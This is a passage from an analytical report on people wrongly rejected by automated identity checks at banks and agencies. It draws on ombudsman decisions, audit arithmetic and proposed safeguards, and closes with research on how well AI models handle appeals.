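In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6043002* (2026), the ombudsman sided with Zopa, a digital bank, after it declined Ms H's application. She has dyspraxia, which affects her coordination, and could not take a passport photo that Zopa's automated system would accept. A relative who isn't disabled also tried and failed. Zopa would not take the image by email or a document by post, and it had no branch. The ombudsman found that Zopa had given her ten days, that she had been able to get help, and that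 there was no evidence she had told the bank her disability was causing the difficulty.

The ombudsman concluded that the relative had simply been unsuccessful "on this occasion", but two people's failures could equally suggest a fault in the software or the passport. A Zopa employee could have looked at the rejected images to find out, but the decision doesn't mention anyone doing so.

Telling the bank about a disability early improves a customer's position, but may not be enough. Mr W told Triodos that his hands shake and that he could not use an adaptive device to take a selfie. Wood still rejected his complaint in *DRN-5737540* (2025) and suggested that he ask a trusted friend or a professional to take the picture. This may well work, but it makes his access to a bank depend on someone else's help.

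A customer can also win a complaint and receive little money. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5714647* (2025), Monzo had wrongly told a man trying to recover a £32 refund that it couldn't verify him by phone, and he received £50. The Service's *DRN-6103720* (2026) gives less than £100 as the usual range for a single mistake.

These cases don't show how often complaints succeed, because they leave out people who got a quick solution and people who gave up. Ombudsmen decide only the disputes that neither the firm nor an investigator could settle. The cases do suggest what persuades an ombudsman. Ms J could show that she had repeatedly followed the bank's instructions and that the bank had kept giving her the same ones.

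### Data requests, regulators and courts

A data-access request obliges a firm to send someone a copy of the personal data it holds about her. The copy may show which image the software used or what staff wrote, which could support a complaint or a claim, but the request can't itself reverse a rejection. UK firms generally have a month to answer, or up to three for complex requests. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6182140* (2026), Monzo took about 13 months to answer.

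The customer in that case, Mr M, had refused to record any more selfie videos and could not reach his money. He regained access after a Monzo agent, in autumn 2025, moved his savings into his main account and suggested that he use the UK's account-switching service, which transferred the balance to another bank. The ombudsman awarded him £150 and told Monzo to delete the later verification videos, but did not blame the bank for insisting on a selfie in the first place.

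A failed identity check can also block a request for information. In *DRN-5973455*, Dhuphar told another Monzo customer that he would have to pass the bank's security checks before it gave him anything further. A bank has to be careful because an impostor could ask for the same file.

Regulators can fine a firm and change how it treats everyone, but they rarely decide whether one person gets an account. They are also slow; the Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 over deactivations that began in 2018. A complaint to a regulator is therefore more likely to help future applicants than the person who complains.

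A court has powers that an ombudsman lacks. Ms H's ombudsman told her that she would need to go to court for a ruling that the bank had broken equality law. Going to court takes too much money and time for most people. Manjang's claim against Uber took more than two years to settle, and a regulator paid part of the legal costs.

In the United States, the contract may also prevent a user from suing in court. ID.me's terms require private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *ID.me terms required for IRS sign-in* (2026). A user whose first problem comes after those 30 days can no longer opt out.

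### Where appeals get stuck

Firms often put the help desk behind the login that has failed. Revolut repeatedly told Mr B to use its live chat, which he could open only from inside the app. A customer who can't log in needs a phone number or web form that works without an account.

Insisting on another verification method can make things worse. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5956409* (2026), a Revolut customer didn't want to take a selfie to switch off a security feature and kept asking for an alternative. The bank apparently found this suspicious and blocked his whole account, and he had to record a video to unblock it. The ombudsman supported the bank. A thief with a stolen phone would try to avoid the camera, but so would a customer who can't use it, and staff can't tell them apart without asking why.

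When a firm or agency buys its identity checks from a vendor, each may treat a wrong rejection as the other's problem, so the rejected person can't tell which of them could reverse it. ID.me told Congress that it has no role in deciding who is eligible for benefits, and that government agencies generally provide the alternatives to its online checks. Yet Texas denied Lucy's claim because she had failed the check. When reporters asked New York's labor department about ID.me's performance, it told them to file a public records request.

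Many customers also have to appeal without knowing what they are accused of. Nagla held in *DRN-5956600* that Revolut was "under no obligation" to give a detailed explanation to a customer whose account it had closed. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5313819* (2025), a customer believed that reinstalling Revolut's app had triggered its demand for his passport. The ombudsman rejected this explanation based on confidential evidence that the customer never saw.

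In the UK, as in the EU, a bank that has reported a suspicion of money laundering may be barred from telling the customer. Staff who fear breaking that rule may say nothing even when the problem is an ordinary fault, such as an unreadable photo. The customer can't tell whether the silence is due to the rule or to poor service.

### How much can a firm explain without helping fraudsters?

Firms argue that giving rejected users detailed reasons teaches criminals how to pass the checks. ID.me gave this reason for saying little publicly about its one-to-many search of earlier users' selfies. The search flagged about eight users in 10,000, and a person reviewed each case. The argument is a good reason to keep the search's settings secret, but a much weaker reason to hide that the search exists, because an honest user who doesn't know about it can't guess that the company may have confused her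 with her twin.

The argument also depends on how many attempts a fraudster gets. If he could make fakes of any chosen quality, he could locate a threshold on a 100-point scale to within one point from seven pass-or-fail results, because each result halves the range and 2⁷ = 128. Hiding the score would then protect very little. Limiting attempts protects more, though a fraudster with many stolen identities can spread his attempts across them. Exact scores would still help him, since they would show whether each change improved the fake.

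A reasonable division would look like this.

| Information | Value to an honest applicant | Value to a fraudster | Should the firm tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photo was too dark | High | Low, because he can see that himself | Yes |
| The face check failed, but the document passed | High | Moderate | Usually |
| Which personal detail didn't match | High | High, because he can correct stolen data | Ask for proof of address or name instead |
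| The exact score and threshold | Low | High | No |
| Which phone or email signals looked suspicious | Moderate | High | Not in detail |
| Where to appeal, and what other evidence counts | High | Low | Always |

Companies can tell honest applicants most of what they need to know without helping fraudsters. For example, Triodos told Mr W that his pictures were in dark shadow, which helped him and revealed nothing about the bank's defences.

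If the firm still withholds some evidence from the customer, it can show that evidence to someone independent, as Revolut did with the ombudsman. This is better than asking the customer to trust the firm, but an outsider may miss an error that she would recognise at once, such as a second address flagged as suspicious that belongs to her mother.

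## Which safeguards protect wrongly rejected people when review is removed?

The best protection is to let software accept applicants on its own and leave every final refusal to a person. A firm that also automates refusals can still reduce the harm by offering better retries, limited access while a case is open, and a review by someone who can change the result. Firms rarely publish outcomes for genuine applicants from before and after adopting these measures, so most of the evidence is indirect.

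| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software accepts, people refuse | Software errors that nobody checks | Reviewing every rejection | Strong that the errors exist, mixed on how many reviewers catch |
| Choice of a manual check at the start | Software that can't handle someone's face | Slower checks and some lost fraud detection | In use, but without published results |
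| Retries that explain the problem | Bad photos | Very little | Good for chance failures, none for lasting ones |
| Separate labels for "could not verify" and "suspected fraud" | Honest people treated as suspects | Changes to software and records | Cases and cost estimates |
| Limited access | Missed wages and bills | Some fraud losses | Cases show the harm, but not how well the remedy works |
| Deadlines | Cases that stay open for months | Spare staff | Ombudsman decisions show the delays |
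| Second look with new evidence | Facts the software never saw | Trained staff | Many successful appeals in California |

### Automating only the acceptances

In the earlier worked example, the software accepts 88,400 of 100,000 applicants. If the bank automates only those acceptances, it saves 88% of the cost of reviewing everyone, and a person still reviews each application the software rejects.

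The arrangement can deteriorate without anyone deciding to end it. If a manager makes the software stricter, more cases reach the reviewers, who then have less time for each. Reviewers who used to spend 12 minutes on a case may end up confirming the software's answer in 20 seconds. The bank should therefore track how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result.

Mass attacks are harder to handle. If a criminal submits 50,000 fake applications overnight, reviewing them at 12 minutes each would take 10,000 hours. A reviewer could instead check a sample, refuse the applications that share a device or a generated face, and give everyone in the batch a way to object. It is unclear whether one human decision about a whole batch would satisfy the EU's Article 76(5).

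### A choice of manual checking at the start

Some people know in advance that face software will fail them. The home-rental platform Airbnb lets some users choose between automatic and manual photo review, according to its help page *Facial recognition for identity verification and preventing identity misuse*. Software compares the selfie with the identity document in automatic review, and an employee does so in manual review. If the software can't match the photos, the user gets a manual review or takes another selfie, and can switch to manual review at that point.

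This spares someone with facial paralysis repeated failed attempts, as long as the manual route doesn't include a blink test. It won't help an applicant whose surname has changed, because the employee only compares photos. The manual route also isn't always safer for genuine users. According to Uber's records, the only face check Manjang failed was reviewed by people.

Letting users choose manual review also weakens fraud detection. In some parts of the Americas, when a user consents to the automatic check, Airbnb and its vendors can keep a template of the user's face for up to a year and compare it with those of other users who have consented. Airbnb doesn't run that comparison on people who choose manual review, so a fraudster with several stolen identities has a reason to choose it. A bank could partly compensate by checking for repeated devices or document numbers, which doesn't require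 a face template.

### Retries and separate labels

A retry helps most when the app names a problem that the user can fix, such as glare on the licence. The app should stop asking once another attempt is unlikely to work. In the earlier illustration of retries, a third attempt would let in about 160 more people out of 100,000, while about 6,000 others would fail again. After two failures at the same step, the firm should offer a different method. The ombudsman reached a similar view about Ms J, whom Monzo kept asking for selfie videos.

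If the firm labels "could not verify" separately from "suspected fraud", it can automatically make that offer to people it only failed to verify. Temoshok and colleagues treat failed fraud checks separately from ordinary errors, such as a missing document, an unavailable outside service or a blurred picture. An outage should not use up one of the applicant's attempts or count as suspicious behaviour.

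People whom the software flags for suspected fraud need a more careful check. The guidelines recommend that services consider how recent their fraud data are. A phone number that a criminal used four years ago may now belong to someone else. A firm should also have a person confirm the suspicion before it shares a fraud marker, since other firms may act on the marker long after the first firm has corrected its mistake.

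### Limited access and deadlines

Limited access lowers the cost of being wrong about a fraudster. If spending limits cap the bank's loss at $100 instead of $1,000, the cut-off for refusing an applicant under the earlier cost rule rises from a 2.9% chance of fraud to

30 / (30 + 100) ≈ 23%.

The bank can then provisionally accept many people it would otherwise have refused. This assumes that a limited account is worth as much to the bank as a full one, and that the limits also stop criminals from moving victims' money through it. A cap on card spending alone wouldn't stop those transfers.

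If an existing customer fails an identity check, the bank could still let her receive wages and pay the landlord and electricity company she has paid for months, while blocking payments to anyone new. A thief would gain almost nothing from those payments. The EU's new regulation forbids banks to take on customers they can't verify, so in the EU this safeguard is likely to be more useful to existing customers than to new applicants.

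Deadlines stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent. Temoshok and colleagues require a written policy for finishing the process promptly once the applicant "has met all of the requirements", but a wrongly rejected applicant usually can't meet one of them, so the deadline should run from when she first reports the problem.

The firm also has to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. Automatic refusal would turn away genuine applicants because of the firm's backlog, while automatic approval would let fraudsters get through by flooding the queue and waiting. A better default is to pass the case to a senior employee and keep limited access open. The firm should publish the longest waits as well as the average that the NIST guidelines recommend tracking, because the average can be short even when some people wait far longer. If 95 cases take one day each and five take 60 days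 each, the average is just under four days.

### A second look that can change the result

A useful second look requires new evidence and a reviewer who has the authority to act on it. NIST's trusted referees are one model. The July 2026 *Implementation Guide* from ATARC, a forum for government and industry technologists, supports a broad reading of NIST's rule on overriding software. The guide includes face matching among the automated steps that staff must be able to overrule, and ties that authority to extra evidence from the applicant. However, NIST did not write the guide, and several of the guide's authors work for identity vendors.

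Researchers call the ability to challenge a decision effectively "contestability". In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) made recommendations for US government systems after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. They argue that an agency must plan for challenges when it first considers automation, because later fixes may be impossible.

One of their recommendations is that people be able to meet a legal standard with evidence the software's designers left out. A bank, for example, has a legal duty to verify who the customer is, and a selfie is only one way to do that. A woman who can't pass the selfie check should be able to present a marriage certificate, a letter from a shelter or anything else relevant to her identity, and the reviewer should have to consider it.

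Landau and colleagues also want systems to be able to reproduce old decisions. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant in March, its vendor updates the face matcher in April, and she appeals in May. If her original photos now pass, the bank should know whether the new software or a changed match threshold made the difference, because other people rejected in March may have the same problem. It can find out only if it recorded the software version and threshold it used in March.

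They also recommend that agencies monitor how many people challenge decisions, since a high rate may point to a faulty system. A low rate is much less informative, because it could mean either that the software works or that people can't find the appeal form. These recommendations are based on expert judgment, not a trial, but the cases at Revolut and Uber show what can happen without good records or a reviewer who can see them.

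### Auditing a random sample of rejections

A firm that relies on appeals to find its errors will miss wrongly rejected people who never appeal. It can estimate the total number of wrong rejections by verifying the identities of a random sample of rejected applicants.

Suppose a bank samples 400 of its 11,600 rejections and establishes that 320 came from genuine people. The share is 80%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

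1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 percentage points. The bank therefore probably rejected between 8,800 and 9,700 genuine people. If nearly all of its 88,400 accepted applicants were genuine, its false rejection rate was about 9,300 out of 97,700, or 9.5%.

A simple random sample may say little about small groups. If only 20 of the 400 people have a disability, the margin for them is about 18 points. The bank can sample more heavily from the groups or rejection types that interest it, as long as it weights the results afterwards. For example, it might have 8,400 rejections labelled "could not verify" and 3,200 labelled "suspected fraud", and audit 200 of each. If 95% of the first sample and 56% of the second are genuine, the overall share is

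(8,400 × 0.95 + 3,200 × 0.56) / 11,600 ≈ 84%.

Pooling the 400 cases would give 75.5%, because suspected fraudsters are half of the sample but just over a quarter of all rejections.

#### How to establish who was genuine

The audit needs better evidence than the original decision used. An auditor who only looks at the same photos will repeat some of the software's mistakes. In the worked example, ordinary reviewers approve 70% of the rejected applicants although 84% are genuine, so an audit that relied on them would underestimate how many people were wrongly rejected.

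Auditors could instead read the chip in a passport, meet the applicant in a branch or on a video call, or check a document with the authority that issued it. They could also write to the named person at an address from an official record and ask whether she applied. If she says no, someone has probably used her identity. Mixing in some accepted applications, without telling the auditors which are which, would help show whether they approve or reject too readily.

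Many people won't reply. Suppose 250 of the 400 prove that they are genuine, the bank finds that 30 are fraudsters, and 120 don't respond. The genuine share could then be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, which is much wider than the 4-point margin. A second attempt by letter or phone, with payment for people's time, would narrow the range. The bank shouldn't assume that everyone who doesn't respond is a criminal, just as California couldn't assume that of the claimants who never opened its email.

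#### People who gave up

The audit must also cover people who abandoned the process. NIST recommends counting them separately from people who fail, and counting failures at each step. Looking only at failures can badly mislead a firm, because if an app keeps asking for another selfie until the user closes it, that user is recorded as abandoning the process, and the failure rate falls even though no more people have been verified.

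Suppose 5,000 people abandon their applications and a sample suggests that 2,000 of them are genuine applicants who wanted to continue but couldn't. An audit of rejections would miss all 2,000. The firm needs to ask people why they stopped, because others will have changed their minds or gone to fetch a passport. It can ask only if the app collects a phone number or email address early on, and it will still miss people who read the list of accepted documents and never started.

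### Removing review in stages

A bank that wants to remove reviewers should find out first which decisions would change. A cautious removal could go like this:

1. Run the new software beside the existing reviewers, who continue to make the decisions without seeing its answers.
2. Use new evidence to settle the cases on which they disagree, along with a sample of those that both reject.
3. Automate the acceptances.
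4. Automate one type of refusal at a time, starting with those in which the trial found the fewest genuine people, and only where the law allows it.
5. Continue the random audits, and restore review if the results cross limits that the bank set beforehand.

For example, in a trial of 1,000 applicants, the software might reject 50 people whom the reviewers accept, and the reviewers might reject 15 whom the software accepts. Further checks find that 40 of the 50 and five of the 15 are genuine, and that the other ten in each group are fraudsters. Replacing the reviewers with the software would stop as many fraudsters as before but reject 35 more genuine people per 1,000 applicants. The 93.5% agreement rate between the software and the reviewers would not show this increase.

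The bank should break these disagreements down by group, although it may not know its customers' ethnicity or disabilities. Temoshok and colleagues suggest using data that organisations already hold, such as age, sex or postal area, rather than collecting more personal information. The bank can't learn from a postal area that the software fails people who can't blink, so it would also need to test the software with paid volunteers who have facial differences and other disabilities. It would need enough volunteers to trust a clean result, because even if none of 60 failed, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

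Landau and colleagues add that a pilot should not leave people worse off than the old system would have. In the first stages, a reviewer should therefore still check each rejection before it takes effect. Once the bank automates a type of rejection, it can no longer guarantee that nobody will be worse off, which is a good reason to automate rejections last or not at all.

#### Limits that bring review back

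The bank should write down its limits before launch, when nobody has a reason to defend the new system. They might cover the share of audited refusals that involved genuine users, gaps between groups, successful appeals and waiting times. For example, the bank might restore review if more than 10% of 400 audited refusals involved genuine users. If the true share is 8%, about one audit in 16 will exceed that limit by chance. That seems acceptable, since a false alarm leads only to a few weeks of reviewing.

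A limit is useless if the bank has already dismissed everyone who could review decisions. Landau and colleagues call the ability to leave automation an "off-ramp". For a bank, this means keeping some trained reviewers, who can carry out the audits until they are needed for reviews.

#### Staffing for the busiest day

The fallback needs spare capacity because applications and software failures can peak on the same day. Suppose 10,000 people apply on a normal day, 3% need a video call, and each agent can take 18 calls a day. Seventeen agents can take 306 calls, just above the usual 300. If applications double on the same day that a faulty update doubles the failure rate, the agents face 1,200 calls, and 894 people are still waiting at the end of the day. Even if everything returns to normal the next morning, the team can clear only six extra cases a day and needs 149 days to catch up. A team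 of 25 would need five days.

A bank can reduce the risk by avoiding software updates during busy periods and by training other staff to help. It can also let people book appointments, which ID.me stopped doing when its queues grew. NIST suggests in-person checks at community centres, post offices, partner businesses or applicants' homes. These checks would help people without a good internet connection, though home visits are expensive.

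### Fraudsters appeal too

A weak fallback lets in fraudsters whom the main check stopped. In the worked example, the software stops 90% of fraudsters. If all of those appeal and the fallback wrongly passes 15% of them, the share of fraudsters who get in rises from 10% to 23.5%. If each can make three independent attempts, the share rises to about 45%. Fraudsters may also be more persistent than honest applicants. If all the rejected fraudsters appeal but only half of the wrongly rejected people do, fraudsters make up 27% of appeals, compared with 15.5% of rejections.

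The fallback should therefore be as secure as the main route, but it doesn't have to use the same test. A passport chip and a branch visit can provide strong evidence about someone who can't take a usable selfie. Personal questions are a poor substitute because criminals may have stolen the answers. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services from using them to verify identity. They also require agents on video calls to make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face, which can expose a deepfake. Agents would have to adapt these requests for some disabled callers.

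The type of document evidence also matters. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) tested several open-source image generators. They could imitate a document's layout and colours but had trouble producing forgeries that would survive forensic examination. The paper also notes real cases of people passing onboarding checks with deepfaked or manipulated documents, so imperfect forgeries can be good enough. It encourages banks to check holograms, microprinting and inks that change with the viewing angle. On a video call, an agent can ask the applicant to tilt the card, which isn't possible with an emailed scan. Email may still be a good way for someone like Ms H, whose photos Zopa's app rejected, to start an appeal, but the bank would need stronger evidence to settle it.

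The NIST guidelines require the service to notify the applicant at a validated address or phone number after a successful check and explain how to dispute the result. This gives the real owner of the identity a chance to report an impostor who gets through the fallback. The guidelines also recommend counting fraud separately for each type of check. If accounts opened through the fallback have much more fraud than the others, the bank can strengthen that route without closing it to everyone.

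### Can an AI model take the second look?

General AI models can read documents, compare images and talk to applicants, so a firm may want to use one to handle appeals. Their record on comparing faces is mixed. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) found that open models lagged behind specialised face software on tasks that demanded high precision. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine small open models and measured their equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set so that it wrongly rejects matching pairs as often as it wrongly accepts non-matching ones. The best model, which had extra training on faces, scored 5.1% on one set of photographs and 29.5% on another.

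Those results don't show what the strongest current models can do. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) reports that a combination of general models beat specialised face matchers and produced written explanations meant to help people challenge a decision. But a plausible explanation may not describe why the model gave its answer, so an applicant shouldn't have to disprove the explanation to win an appeal.

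Models also vary widely in how well they spot fakes. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 was right 82.5% of the time on average when it had a second image for comparison, while Gemini 2.5 scored 45.5%, worse than guessing. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, describes one test in which the general model GPT-4o noticed inconsistent fonts and logical contradictions. Models tuned specifically to detect forgeries failed to cope with altered text. The survey calls such methods promising but incomplete.

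An appeal also involves weighing facts, which may be where a general model helps most. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested AI agents as bank analysts in simulated KYC cases. In one case, a customer had the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public role calls for extra checks. The customer's date of birth and nationality showed that this was a different person, so the right decision was to approve. When one coordinating agent passed work to others, Qwen2.5-32B found these facts in 16 of 25 runs but left them out of the written handoff in 14 of those 16. The deciding agent then treated the match as unresolved.

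A stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, lost such facts in only one of 18 runs with the same arrangement. Those runs included both cases of this kind and cases in which the fact at issue pointed to a risk. A single agent lost none, because it never handed the case over. Only eight of 596 runs met every requirement, but both models are old and the customers followed a script. Newer models may do far better. Human reviewers who get a summary instead of the original documents could miss such facts too.

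Rejected applicants also need accurate information from the AI agent. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that how closely banking agents followed conduct rules depended on the software around the model. Some agents processed a customer's withdrawal from a credit agreement and then said that the deadline for withdrawing had passed. A scripted follow-up question may have encouraged this mistake. Still, an applicant who is wrongly told that her appeal is closed may never send the document that would have settled it. Banks should therefore test the complete system, including what it tells customers, not just the model.

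An AI review is unlikely to count as human intervention under European law, since the GDPR and Article 76(5) both refer to a human. A person could use an AI model's analysis and still make the decision, but an employee who approves whatever the model recommends would add little, legally or practically. In Brazil, a review by an AI model alone would satisfy the law.

An AI model that can approve appeals but not refuse them could still help many applicants. For example, it might use a marriage certificate to explain a changed surname, confirm the certificate with the issuing office, and open the account, even at night. In the EU, even that approval might need a person under the strict reading of Article 76(5). The model should pass any appeal it can't approve to a human reviewer, along with the original documents.
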